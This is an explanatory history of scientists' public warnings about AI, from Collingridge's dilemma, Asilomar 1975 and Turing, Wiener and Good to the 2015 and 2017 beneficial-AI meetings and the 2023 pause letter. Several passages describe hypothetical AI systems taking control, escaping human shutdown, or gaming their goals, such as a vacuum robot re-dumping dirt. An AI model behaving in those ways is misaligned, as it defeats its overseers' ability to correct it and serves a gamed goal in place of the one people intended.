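# How Scientists Have Warned the Public About AI, and the Goal of AI Research That Benefits Society

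## Why scientists warn the public about their own research

Since the mid-2010s, researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have regularly warned the public about their own field. They have signed open letters (public statements that carry weight because of who signs them), met in expert panels, drafted principles, contributed to international scientific reports and, in some cases, left AI companies to speak out. Their concerns range from lost jobs and deliberate misuse to existential risk, the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent, severe loss of human control over the future. Most of the recent warnings concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable AI systems at a given time and the companies that build them. Many of the same researchers have also tried to make benefiting society a stated aim of AI research, alongside making systems more capable.

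Physicists warned the public about the hydrogen bomb in the 1950s, and molecular biologists warned about gene-splicing in the 1970s. People who worry about AI still use both cases as models. The first warnings about AI date from the early 1950s, decades before any machine could do what they described.

### The dilemma of control

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the "dilemma of control," a difficulty that all such warnings face. He reasoned that people can avoid a technology's harms only if they know that it is or will be harmful and can still change it. These two conditions seldom hold at the same time. "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen," he wrote, as quoted in Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018). By the time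 the need is obvious, change has become expensive and slow.

*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, describes why a technology becomes harder to control as people learn more about its risks. People need experience with a technology to understand its risks well enough to say which controls would help. But while they gain that experience, people and institutions arrange their behaviour around the technology, and groups form with an interest in keeping it going.

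Scientists who build a technology see it before anyone else does, so they may be able to warn the public about its harms while it is still easy to change course. At that early stage, they cannot prove that the harms will occur. The public has to take the warning largely on trust, from people who may be mistaken and whose colleagues often disagree with them. If everyone takes precautions and no harm follows, it can be very hard to tell whether the precautions worked or the danger never existed.

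Collingridge thought people could still control technology by preferring decisions they can easily correct when they turn out badly, which makes it less important to predict well. In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling apply his work to current debates about who should answer for new technologies and how much say experts should have. The biologists' case raises that last question sharply.

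### The manifesto and the moratorium

On 23 December 1954 the philosopher Bertrand Russell gave a BBC radio talk, "Man's Peril", about what a nuclear war would do. According to McMaster University's *Remember your humanity, and forget the rest*, Russell thought an authoritative statement of scientific opinion was a crucial first step towards preventing one. That statement appeared the following July. Pugwash's *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (1955) gives the text and its eleven signatories, including the physicists Max Born and Joseph Rotblat, the chemist Linus Pauling, and Albert Einstein, who had died a few months before its publication.

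In the 1955 Russell-Einstein Manifesto, the signatories wrote as members of the human species and tried to avoid any word that would appeal to one side of the Cold War. They argued that the public still pictured nuclear war as the loss of cities, when fallout was the worse danger. Dust from the Bikini test had already reached Japanese fishermen and their catch. The experts they relied on said that the worst results were possible and that nobody could rule them out, but none called them certain. The signatories added that "the men who know most are the most gloomy". They expected a ban on the weapons alone to fail, since in wartime each side would start building them again for fear that the other would. So they asked governments to admit publicly that a world war could not serve their purposes. Agreement took some work even among eleven people, and in three footnotes the physicist Frédéric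 Joliot-Curie and the geneticist Hermann Muller qualify what they were signing.

The manifesto led to a lasting institution, the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs. Pugwash's *London Launch of the Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (1955) traces the conferences directly to the manifesto, through a 1957 meeting of scientists at Pugwash, Nova Scotia. This is the organisation's account of its own origins, though the sequence is clear enough. In Collingridge's terms, the manifesto came late. Its signatories had evidence from Hiroshima of a kind that later scientists would lack, but the weapons were already part of the rivalry between two blocs, and scientists could not recall them.

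The biologists acted much earlier. By the early 1970s they could join genetic material from very different organisms and grow the result in bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA. According to The Scientist's *Another Asilomar*, they worried, for example, that disease-causing genes put into the common laboratory bacterium *E. coli* might turn it into a carrier of cancer. No such accident had happened, but in July 1974 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences published a letter asking colleagues to stop certain experiments and urging an international meeting to decide what to do next. Scientists widely accepted the voluntary moratorium. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues record in *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference* that the meeting took place on 24–27 February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in Pacific Grove, California. About 140 people came,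 most of them biologists, with some lawyers and physicians.

Participants at the Asilomar conference agreed that most recombinant DNA research should resume under safeguards. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, bases the safeguards on two principles: containment should be part of every experiment's design from the start, and it should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. The statement sets out four levels of containment.

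| Level | Experiments | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Hazards that scientists can assess accurately and expect to be very small | Lab coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | New types of organism that, on the available information, should not cause appreciably more disease or ecological change | No pipetting by mouth, access for laboratory staff only, safety cabinets for work that produces aerosols |
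| Moderate | Some probability of an agent with a significant potential for disease or ecological disruption | Gloves, filtered vacuum lines, negative air pressure, host organisms that multiply poorly outside the laboratory |
| High | Potentially severe disease or ecological disruption | Air locks, showers and changes of clothing, treatment of exhaust air and waste, rigorously tested host organisms |

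They placed experiments that nobody should do yet above the top level: cloning DNA from highly pathogenic organisms, cloning toxin genes, and growing more than ten litres of culture where the product might be harmful. They offered these guidelines to individual scientists for use until national bodies had written codes of practice. That happened quickly in the United States, and the encyclopedia entry *Asilomar Conference* describes the Asilomar guidelines as the model for those of the National Institutes of Health, the government agency for medical research.

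The participants never settled how dangerous the research was. Berg and colleagues write that they were cautious because they knew too little about the risks, and that many of the hazards might prove less serious or less likely than they then suspected. They chose protection that would be strictest at the beginning and would loosen or tighten as evidence came in, with annual workshops to reassess it. This is close to what Collingridge would recommend five years later, which was to make decisions that people can correct. The approach was also easier to carry out because the biologists could name the risky experiments one by one and physically contain them, and because a fair share of the people able to do them could fit into one conference centre.

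AI researchers have found Asilomar the more attractive of the two precedents because it ended in rules and the science continued. Horvitz and Selman, who chaired a 2009 panel of leading AI scientists, chose the same site partly for its symbolism (*AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, 2009). *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (Future of Life Institute, 2023) cites the 1975 conference as the precedent for halting the training of the largest AI models.

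Critics have since objected that Asilomar kept the decision among scientists. The Scientist's *Reconsidering Asilomar* reports that people generally regard the meeting as a success, but describes those present as an elite group of scientists, policymakers and journalists. Five scientists signed the meeting's summary statement as the organising committee, after redrafting it to reflect the participants' votes. The statement treats the public as one of the parties that containment should protect, along with laboratory workers and other species, but makes no provision for consulting the public. It deals with accidental harm, and does not address whether people wanted organisms altered in this way or who would own or profit from the results. A narrow question was probably the only kind that such a meeting could answer in four days. But by choosing the question, the scientists also chose who was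 competent to answer it, and anyone who uses Asilomar as a model for AI will face the same problem.

### Early warnings about AI

In 1951 the British mathematician Alan Turing, who had laid much of the theoretical groundwork for computing, raised the prospect of machines taking control. He did so in a talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (Turing, 1951), for *The '51 Society*, a BBC radio programme made in Manchester in which a panel debated a guest's talk. The regulars included the philosopher Michael Polanyi and the mathematicians Max Newman and Peter Hilton, both of whom had worked with Turing at Bletchley Park, the wartime code-breaking centre. Turing mainly argued that machines could think. He concluded that once machine thinking had begun, it would soon outstrip human powers, and that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage. He did not propose what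 anyone should do about it. The typescript survives in the Turing Digital Archive (*Intelligent machinery, a heretical theory*, 1951). The programme was one evening's argument, mostly with people Turing knew, about machines that did not yet exist, and it is hard to see how it could have started an organised discussion.

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In his 1956 autobiography, quoted in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2017), he described deciding to move "from a position of the greatest secrecy to a position of the greatest publicity" about the possibilities and dangers of the new machines. An early attempt at publicity failed in 1949, when, according to Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer*, The New York Times asked him for an article on the machine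 age, rejected two drafts, and then asked for the first one back to combine them. Wiener declined, and the newspaper never printed the article.

Ten years later, on 27 December 1959, Wiener lectured to a committee of the American Association for the Advancement of Science on science and human welfare, and the journal *Science* published his adapted text the following May. Wiener (1960) began *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* by attacking the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine except what someone put into it. His evidence was a program that played checkers (draughts). It recorded past games and adjusted the weight it gave to each feature of a position, and after 10 to 20 hours of play it could beat the man who had programmed it. Wiener allowed that people might in principle understand any machine they built, but he worried that they would understand it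 too late, because a machine works so much faster than its critics can think.

Wiener distinguished between a paralysed patient, who cannot move, and a patient with ataxia, who has working muscles but falls because he receives no information about where his limbs are. Operators of a fast machine could be in the second position, able to stop it but with no way of knowing when they should. The machine could also be given the wrong purpose. A bottle factory instructed to maximise output could bankrupt its owner by making bottles he couldn't sell. A machine trained on war games could win on points at the cost of national survival if the rules of the game did not match what the country wanted. Wiener concluded that if people cannot intervene once an action has begun, they had better be sure "that the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

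Wiener then applied the argument to scientists. Fifty years in science are like a day in one person's life, he argued, so each researcher sees only a small part of what the work leads to. He concluded that scientists have a duty to imagine the full use of a new power before hurrying to employ it. Collingridge reasoned similarly twenty years later, but Wiener relied on imagination to make up for missing knowledge and proposed no body or procedure for it.

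Arthur Samuel of IBM, who wrote the checkers program that had impressed Wiener, replied within months, also in *Science*. "A machine is not a genie," he wrote (quoted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*). Samuel argued that a machine has no will, and that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or subsidiary ones that follow from the programmer's by rules the programmer laid down. This is a strong answer to the idea of machines with wishes of their own, but a much weaker one to Wiener's main examples, so the two men were partly arguing about different things. The bottle factory has no will either. It carries out its instructions to the letter, and the damage is among the consequences that Samuel called subsidiary.

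Samuel never changed his mind. In draft comments on an older Wiener paper, Samuel (1981) called Wiener's later concern with automation "almost paranoid" and his fears largely unjustified. He also accused Wiener's followers of blaming the computer for human failings. By then, two uneventful decades supported his view, though in the same comments he expected computers to enter many of the domains that Wiener had thought closed to them.

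The press gave Wiener plenty of attention. In *Machines Smarter Than Men*, an interview with U.S. News & World Report, he said there was definitely a danger of computers getting the upper hand, and blamed it mainly on intellectual laziness. Burck (1964), in *Will the computer outwit man*, opened a feature in *Fortune* with the sorcerer's apprentice and Frankenstein's monster. But most of the public's worry was about other things. Hong (2004), in *Man and Machine in the 1960s*, describes a decade preoccupied with automation, unemployment and nuclear war, in which the number of general-purpose digital machines in American manufacturing had grown from seven to about 7,500 in ten years. A learning machine with the wrong purpose was a remote concern by comparison, and the engineer best placed to judge that concern had told the readers of *Science* that it was unfounded.

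I. J. Good's paper is now the most quoted of the early texts, though only a small part of it is a warning. Good, a mathematician who had been chief statistician in Turing's wartime code-breaking team, first presented the material to specialists at a conference on biological communication in Los Angeles in October 1962 and a meeting of electrical engineers in January 1963, according to flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*. Many later writers date the written version, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966), to 1965. Good began it hopefully, asserting in the first sentence that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early.

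I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Later writers mostly say superintelligence, meaning an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Good argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine would be better at it than people are and could design machines better than itself. Those machines could do the same, and human intelligence would fall far behind. He called this an intelligence explosion, meaning a rapid, compounding rise in capability that follows once AI systems design better AI systems. The weak point of the argument is its assumption that each improvement makes the next one easier, or at least not much harder, which doesn't follow from the definition.

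Good wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention that people need ever make. The fuller quotation on Bookmate adds the condition that the machine be "docile enough" to tell us how to keep it under control. In organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*, the passage stops just before that condition. It is also easy to miss in the original paper, which mentions control in one subordinate clause and mostly covers information retrieval, the nature of meaning and groups of brain cells, as material for designing the machine.

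Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, wrote a long essay for the general public. He had also done much of the work on the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system. *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) expanded on a short talk, *Technology and Humanity Reach Crossroads*, at the American Academy of Arts and Sciences in October 1999, and the magazine *Wired* published it in April 2000. Joy wrote that his unease began in 1998, when the inventor Ray Kurzweil persuaded him in a hotel bar that intelligent robots might be close. He had known about moral dilemmas in weapons research but said he had not expected to meet them in his own field.

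Joy warned about robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology because all three raised the prospect of self-replication. A bomb explodes only once, but a robot, an engineered organism or a microscopic machine might copy itself. He also argued that misuse would not require rare materials or large facilities, as nuclear weapons had, so small groups or even individuals could do enormous damage with knowledge alone. On AI, he took up an argument that people would let machines make more and more decisions because the results were better, until switching them off was no longer practical, without ever consciously handing over power. He found this argument in Kurzweil's book and admitted he was uncomfortable when he learned that Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber, had written it. When Joy raised the same material with the computer designer Danny Hillis, Hillis answered that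 the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them.

Joy proposed relinquishment, which meant giving up some lines of research altogether. One rebuttal, *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), appeared within weeks, called this unrealistic, and accused Joy of ignoring the people who had already thought about these technologies. The second charge points to a practical obstacle. Berg's committee had asked its own colleagues to postpone particular experiments for a few months, and those colleagues had a meeting to attend. Joy, a computer architect by his own description, was asking three separate research communities to abandon unspecified parts of their work for good, and he had no standing to convene any of them.

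## Expert panels and closed meetings, 2008 to 2017

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, had the standing that Bill Joy lacked. In 2008 its president commissioned a panel on AI's long-term future, largely because people outside the field had begun to worry about it, and the panel wanted to reassure them. Two more private meetings followed, in Puerto Rico in January 2015 and in California in January 2017. By then the organisers wanted researchers to start preparing for very capable AI.

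### The AAAI panel, 2008–09

AAAI's president, Eric Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft, chaired the panel with Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell University. The panel had 23 other members, nearly all of them established AI researchers, including Andrew Ng, Tom Mitchell and Sebastian Thrun. AAAI asked the panel to respond to fears about losing control of intelligent machines, and mentioned Good's intelligence explosion by name. It also asked whether the field needed guidelines for research. The members discussed these questions by email and phone for several months and then met in private at Asilomar on 21–22 February 2009.

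Horvitz explained his reasons in The New York Times' *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009). He thought the field would eventually have to make some sort of statement, given "the rising voice of the technorati" and the number of people concerned about intelligent machines. He compared the technorati's ideas to the Rapture, when some Christians believe God will carry the faithful up to heaven.

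The panel divided into three subgroups. The first, on pace, concerns and control, reviewed what earlier writers had said about an intelligence explosion. Horvitz and Selman report that the panel as a whole was sceptical that one would happen or that people would lose control of intelligent systems on a large scale. Members still wanted more research on how to understand and verify the behaviour of complex systems. Some also wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion", so that researchers could work out how likely each version of it was. The subgroup suggested telling people outside the field about the "low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and directing their attention to nearer-term problems.

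The chairs did not explain why the panel thought these outcomes unlikely or estimate how unlikely they were, so readers had to take the reassurance on trust.

The second subgroup worked on shorter-term challenges. Its members wanted AI that could protect people's privacy, explain its reasoning and hand control back to a person smoothly. They also discussed malicious software that criminals or hostile governments might build to study a person for a long time and then act in secret. The chairs knew of no such attempt, but they recommended work on defences "in advance of evidence of such criminal efforts". For the danger of losing control of AI, by contrast, the panel mainly proposed reassuring people, along with some research.

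The third subgroup discussed ethics and law. It asked who would be liable when an autonomous system made a costly, unforeseen mistake, and how people would respond to machines that appeared to care about them but had no feelings.

Horvitz and Selman had hoped for a report as crisp and readable as the one from the 1975 meeting on recombinant DNA, but they thought the two situations were very different. The biologists were dealing with a sudden advance, whereas AI scientists openly called their progress somewhat disappointing. The chairs published an interim report in August 2009 and noted that the final one had not yet appeared. AAAI's page on the panel still offers only the chairs' report, some briefing slides and a link to the newspaper coverage.

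That coverage did not help reassure anyone. The New York Times opened its story with scientists "impressed and alarmed" by advances in AI and debating whether to limit research. Readers learned only further down that the scientists generally discounted superintelligence. Mitchell told the newspaper that he had arrived very optimistic and thinking that Joy was far off in his predictions. He said the meeting had made him want to speak out more, particularly about the amount of personal data companies and others were collecting.

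In *Intelligence Explosion*, his slides for the Puerto Rico meeting, Selman recalled that in 2009 the panel had felt that developments needed careful study but no urgent action, and that the warnings, which came from outside AI, were too alarmist. Five years later, he wrote, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds because progress seemed to be accelerating dramatically, mainly because machines were finally beginning to see and hear. For decades researchers had built methods for reasoning and planning that assumed something else would supply the perception. Selman's example was Stanley, a robot car from 2005 that in his view drove "blind". Once perception worked, researchers could use all those older methods.

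Much of the improvement came from neural networks, programs that learn from examples through many simple connected units. The core ideas dated from the mid-1980s and had mostly needed far more computing power and data. Selman admitted that the field had not predicted the improvement, and that many researchers had already moved away from neural networks. This shows that leading researchers could misjudge the pace of their own field over as little as five years, though not that the panel was wrong about loss of control. Slow progress had been one of the chairs' reasons for seeing no urgency.

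Horvitz had meanwhile concluded that one panel could not settle such questions. *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014) describes a permanent successor, which he proposed to Stanford University in early 2014 and Stanford accepted that June. A standing committee with rotating members recruits a new study panel every five years. Each panel works for a year, then publishes a report with recommendations, and Stanford keeps a public archive. This suits the dilemma of control better than a single meeting because a later panel can correct an earlier one, although five years is a long interval given what had happened between 2009 and 2014.

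Horvitz listed 18 topics for the study, including privacy, warfare, the use of AI to sway voters, and loss of control. He expected that delays in bringing useful AI into hospitals and schools would continue to do more harm than the dangers some people had raised. He now treated loss of control as an open question, but he still saw public fear as a risk. He wrote that "anxieties need to be addressed even if they are unwarranted", and he asked whether such anxiety might slow or stop valuable research.

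### Puerto Rico, January 2015

On 1 May 2014, four scientists made the opposite case in The Independent, under a headline that asked whether people were taking AI seriously enough. They were the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook. Hawking, Russell and colleagues (2014) used the Hollywood film *Transcendence* to introduce the subject, and warned that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction could be the worst mistake in history. They wrote that success in creating AI would be the biggest event in human history, and might also be the last. If aliens announced that they would arrive in a few decades, they wrote, people would hardly reply that they would leave the lights on, yet people were treating AI in more or less that way. They said that little serious research was under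 way outside four small non-profit institutes.

One of the four was the Future of Life Institute, founded that year by Tegmark, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and others. It brought AI researchers together in San Juan, Puerto Rico, on 2–5 January 2015. *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (Future of Life Institute, 2015) lists a programme committee that included Russell, both chairs of the AAAI panel, the research director of Google, and the three founders of DeepMind, an AI company that Google had bought. Tallinn paid part of the cost. The institute's group photograph shows nearly 80 people, at least five of whom had served on the 2009 panel.

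The organisers kept journalists out and applied a strict version of the Chatham House Rule. The ordinary rule lets people use what they hear at a meeting but not reveal who said it. In Puerto Rico, nobody could share another person's talk or remarks without permission. Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) called the event "genuinely secretive" and reported that the institute had planned it for at least six months without telling the media.

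The programme mixed worried and unworried people, and covered the job market and the law as well as the distant future. In the session "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", Selman spoke alongside Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* had set out the dangers at length. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work full time on the problem, was also on the panel. The schedule left long breaks for small-group discussions on the beach.

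In the same slides Selman told the meeting that more AI researchers now saw human-level AI approaching, but that they had "no consensus on what should be done about this". He did not think the biologists' reliance on physical containment would transfer well to AI. He thought researchers might agree to ban autonomous lethal drones but would find it much harder to restrict the technologies inside them, such as face recognition, which already existed and had other uses. He suggested building safeguards into AI systems, either as provable limits on their behaviour or as separate AI programs that monitor them.

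The meeting did produce an agreement in the form of an open letter, which circulated at the conference (Future of Humanity Institute, 2015). *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), is dated 11 January and reports over 70 signatories. The letter's own page, Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), is dated 28 October. That date probably reflects a change to the website, because Kumar's *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (2015) has the same date above a press release from 1 July. By September 2026, the signature counter stood at 11,251.

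In the letter, the signatories recommended research to make AI systems "robust and beneficial", and explained that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". They wanted researchers to maximise the benefit of AI to society as well as its capability. People in the field came to call this aim beneficial AI. The signatories wrote that most AI research until then had developed techniques that were not tied to a particular purpose.

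The letter's passage on the huge potential benefits of AI is nearly the same as the one in the 2014 article, except that the signatories hoped to end disease and poverty, while Hawking and colleagues had also mentioned war. Hawking and colleagues then wrote that creating AI might be the last event in human history, whereas the signatories called for research on how to get the benefits "while avoiding potential pitfalls". They did not mention extinction or superintelligence. Yudkowsky could sign this, and so could Yann LeCun, the head of Facebook's AI laboratory, who said later that year that he saw little point in discussing human-level AI.

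Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) set out the research in detail in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, with input from people at the conference. An early version of the paper accompanied the letter. Their short-term priorities began with questions of economics and law, such as which jobs machines would take over first and who should be liable when a self-driving car kills someone. They then divided the technical work on robustness into four areas.

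| Area | What the designer needs to know | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Whether the system meets its formal specification | Mathematical proof that the core of an operating system behaves as specified |
| Validity | Whether a system that meets its specification can still do something unwanted | Writing requirements that match what people want |
| Security | Whether outsiders can manipulate the system | Detecting intrusions and malicious software |
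| Control | Whether people can correct the system once it is running | Handing a car back from the computer to the driver |

Russell and colleagues explained why verification is not enough. A proof about an AI system has the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". If the real environment does not satisfy φ, the proof guarantees nothing. The system may also satisfy ψ and still do harm, because ψ was the wrong requirement. They gave the example of a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible. If it can also empty its container, it will keep dumping the same dirt and cleaning it up. Its designers should have asked for a clean floor. Wiener had made the same point with his bottle factory in 1960. Russell and colleagues added that no proof can remove the problem, because nobody has a formal definition of "beneficial" to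 check the requirement against.

For the long term, Russell and colleagues considered systems that learn as broadly as people do and outperform them at most cognitive tasks. Such a system might rewrite itself many times, and Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a result about the limits of formal proof, prevents it from verifying in any straightforward way a successor that reasons much as it does. They acknowledged that researchers disagreed widely about whether anyone would succeed in building such systems, but replied that few would confidently call the chance negligible. They argued that this was enough to justify a modest research programme, just as people insure a house that probably won't burn down. This is a good argument for inexpensive research, but it would not justify an expensive precaution such as stopping work, because that decision would depend heavily on the size of the risk.

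Days later, on 15 January, CSER (2015) reported that Musk had given $10 million for a grants programme, most of it for technical AI research. In *And the winners are…*, Tegmark (2015) announced that reviewers had chosen 37 teams from almost 300 proposals to receive about $7 million over three years. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, contributed $1,186,000 of this.

Oxford University's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) reports a £1 million grant, about a fifth of the money, to the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed, and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Several of the Oxford institute's researchers had attended the conference, and the Cambridge centre had supported it. Hawking and colleagues had named both among the only four institutes doing serious work, so leaving them out would have been odd. Still, the same small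 group had largely defined the problem, organised the meeting and received some of the money.

The press mostly turned the letter into a story about killer machines. Popular Science complained that CNET and BBC News had put frightening headlines on a measured document. It said they had interviewed no one who had worked on the letter and had relied on old quotations from Musk and Hawking, "the collective voice of AI panic". Selman told the magazine that the letter was meant to calm such fears and draw attention to nearer-term problems. Viktoriya Krakovna, another founder of the Future of Life Institute, was alarmed that reporters had focused on superintelligence. She had wanted to show that AI researchers were responsible people.

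Reporters deserved some of this criticism, but the organisers had made the misreading easy. They had kept journalists out of the meeting, so reporters had only a short text and a list of famous names. Hawking had also warned of the end of human history only eight months before. After Musk announced his gift and talked about outcomes from which civilisation might not recover, Popular Science added an update conceding that it had underplayed how much the institute wanted to act on superintelligence. When the institute announced the grants that summer, Business Insider's headline, *We now know how Elon Musk's $10 million donation will help*, continued with the hope that AI "doesn't end up killing us all".

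By the end of the year the institute thought it had changed the field. Conn (2015) wrote in *The AI Wars*, on the institute's website, that few AI researchers had worried about safety in January, but by December most accepted that it was better to think about it sooner rather than later. She based this largely on a symposium at a major machine-learning conference. Ng, a member of the 2009 panel, said there that worrying about human-level AI was like worrying about travel to the star system Alpha Centauri. He was glad that other people were studying the ethics of AI, but he didn't want to spend his own time on it and was much more concerned about unemployment. Even if Conn was right about the change, the institute's conference was only one possible cause, and she mentioned others, such as Bostrom's book.

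The documents from Puerto Rico left out a major risk, that self-interested technology companies would come to dominate the field, as Brustein (2023) pointed out eight years later in *To Fear AI, or Not, That Is the Question*. Anthony Aguirre, one of the organisers, told Brustein that giant companies had not been competing with one another in 2015. But people at the meeting had noticed the companies. In his slides, Selman listed as one cause of faster progress "strong commercial interests" on a scale new to the field, with Google, Facebook and Baidu as examples. The letter's signatories described a "virtuous cycle" in which small improvements in performance were becoming worth large sums and attracting more investment.

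### Asilomar, January 2017

Two years later the Future of Life Institute organised a sequel at the Asilomar conference centre. The event lasted five days, according to *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017). For the first two days, teams with grants from the 2015 programme reported on their work. A two-and-a-half-day conference followed, with AI researchers from universities and companies and leading figures in economics, law, ethics and philosophy. All three founders of the Cambridge centre gave talks or sat on panels (CSER, 2017).

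The rules at Asilomar were a little looser than in Puerto Rico. The institute published talks and slides if the speaker agreed, and a blogger who attended could write about the event. Slate Star Codex's *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (2017) explains that the organisers discouraged detailed accounts of who said what, so that people would not have to worry about what they said.

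This time the organisers wanted a list of principles. The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) says they aimed to identify the community's shared vision for AI, "should it exist", and explains how they drew up the list.

1. Before the conference, they read reports on the opportunities and threats of AI and compiled a long list of opinions on how to manage it.
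2. They looked for overlaps and condensed the opinions into a set of draft principles.
3. They surveyed the people who were going to attend, asked for improvements and additions, and revised the draft heavily.
4. At Asilomar, small groups discussed the principles. They improved some, proposed several new ones, and in some cases wrote competing versions of the same principle.
5. The organisers then surveyed everyone at the conference on every version of every principle.

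The final list had 23 principles. The organisers state that at least 90 per cent of the participants supported each one, but they don't say how many people answered the final survey, what counted as support, or which proposals fell short. The rejected proposals would have been at least as informative as the accepted ones, since they would have shown where AI researchers disagreed.

A threshold that high also favours principles that people can read in different ways, and a count of support can make those people look as if they agree. Under one of the 23, people should avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI because there is no consensus. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, agreed with it as a scientist but was bothered that it seemed to imply superhuman AI might arrive very soon. He thought this was a distraction from job losses and terrorism.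 Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville endorsed the same principle because he thought researchers should assume that AI would become as capable as possible and prepare for that.

The institute then opened the list for signature, and *Asilomar AI Principles* (Future of Life Institute, 2017) shows 5,720 names. Signing was voluntary, and the conference created no body to interpret the principles or check whether anyone followed them. Several principles address how AI's benefits should reach the public, and companies later made more specific commitments on that subject.

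### The case for closed doors

The organisers' main argument for privacy was that it let people speak candidly. Two statements by Selman offer a little evidence for this. At the Puerto Rico meeting, he said many researchers had changed their minds about human-level AI "and beyond". A few days later, he told Popular Science that a takeover by superintelligent AI was "not that big of a worry for us". The statements are consistent, since a person may expect powerful AI without expecting it to take over. But he stressed the change to his colleagues and the lack of worry to a reporter. If that was typical, privacy helped researchers talk openly with one another, while the public heard a blander version.

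They also hoped to find common ground, and in Puerto Rico they found some. Aguirre remembered the mood as positive and collegial. Within a weekend, people who disagreed about superintelligence agreed on a research programme, which others funded. It's hard to imagine Yudkowsky and LeCun reaching that agreement through newspaper articles. But the public saw only what everyone agreed on. The signatories wrote of a "broad consensus" that AI was progressing steadily, and did not include the remark in Selman's slides that there was no consensus on what to do.

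In *Getting democracy wrong*, Blue and Hogan (2024) make the fullest case against the 2017 meeting. They object that it was by invitation only and that the public had no say in its agenda. They name well-known critics of AI who were absent, including Timnit Gebru, Joy Buolamwini and Safiya Noble, who had studied how existing systems harm people who are already disadvantaged. Publicly funded scientists had organised the 1975 meeting, but Blue and Hogan write that wealthy people and technology institutions with a financial interest in AI ran the 2017 one.

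Some of their argument goes too far. They see the principles as a way to promote longtermism, the view that protecting people in the distant future should be a priority now, and say that the conference focused on existential risk. But the principles also cover personal data and autonomous weapons, and Weld, who supported them, was more worried about jobs. Blue and Hogan also put attendance at over 1,000, which is hard to believe for an invitation-only event with small discussion groups and is probably a mistake for 100.

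Their objection about membership is stronger, and it applies to the earlier meetings too. The 2009 panel consisted almost entirely of computer scientists, even in its subgroup on ethics and law, which saw the need to involve ethicists, psychologists and legal scholars. The Puerto Rico meeting included a long session on how AI would affect workers, with speakers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Oxford and the consulting firm McKinsey, but the programme lists nobody from a trade union.

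Paul Berg, who had organised the 1975 meeting, supported parts of both arguments. In 2009 he told The New York Times that scientists should engage the public early, before opposition hardened as it had over genetically modified food. Blue and Hogan quote him as saying a year earlier that scientists from publicly funded institutions should seek common cause with the public, and that once corporate scientists dominate a field, "it will simply be too late". They also describe a follow-up meeting in 2000, attended by many of the original organisers. Participants concluded that the 1975 model no longer suited new technologies, partly because commercial interests had become too strong and partly because views had become too polarised for consensus.

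Researchers have a good reason to meet without reporters when they want to find out what their colleagues really think about a technical risk, and they can publish the result for others to criticise, as Russell and colleagues did. They have a weaker reason to meet privately when they are deciding which values AI should serve, because their expertise gives them no special authority on that question. In 2017 the organisers used the same method for both kinds of question. Only invited people could propose a principle, change its wording or vote on it, and everyone else could sign once the list was final.

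## Open letters and how they work

Most open letters about AI come about much as the Asilomar principles did. A small group writes a text, persuades well-known people to sign it, gives it to the press and then often invites the public to add their names. This costs far less than a conference or a scientific report. But few readers can judge the technical claims themselves, so they judge the letter by who signed it. A letter loses much of its force if some signatures are fake or some signatories disagree with the text.

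Both of these things happened with the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), usually called the pause letter. The letter is dated 22 March 2023, about a week after the AI company OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable model. In this debate, a pause means a halt in training more capable AI systems, either for a set time or until certain conditions hold. The signatories called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.

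### How organisers make a letter

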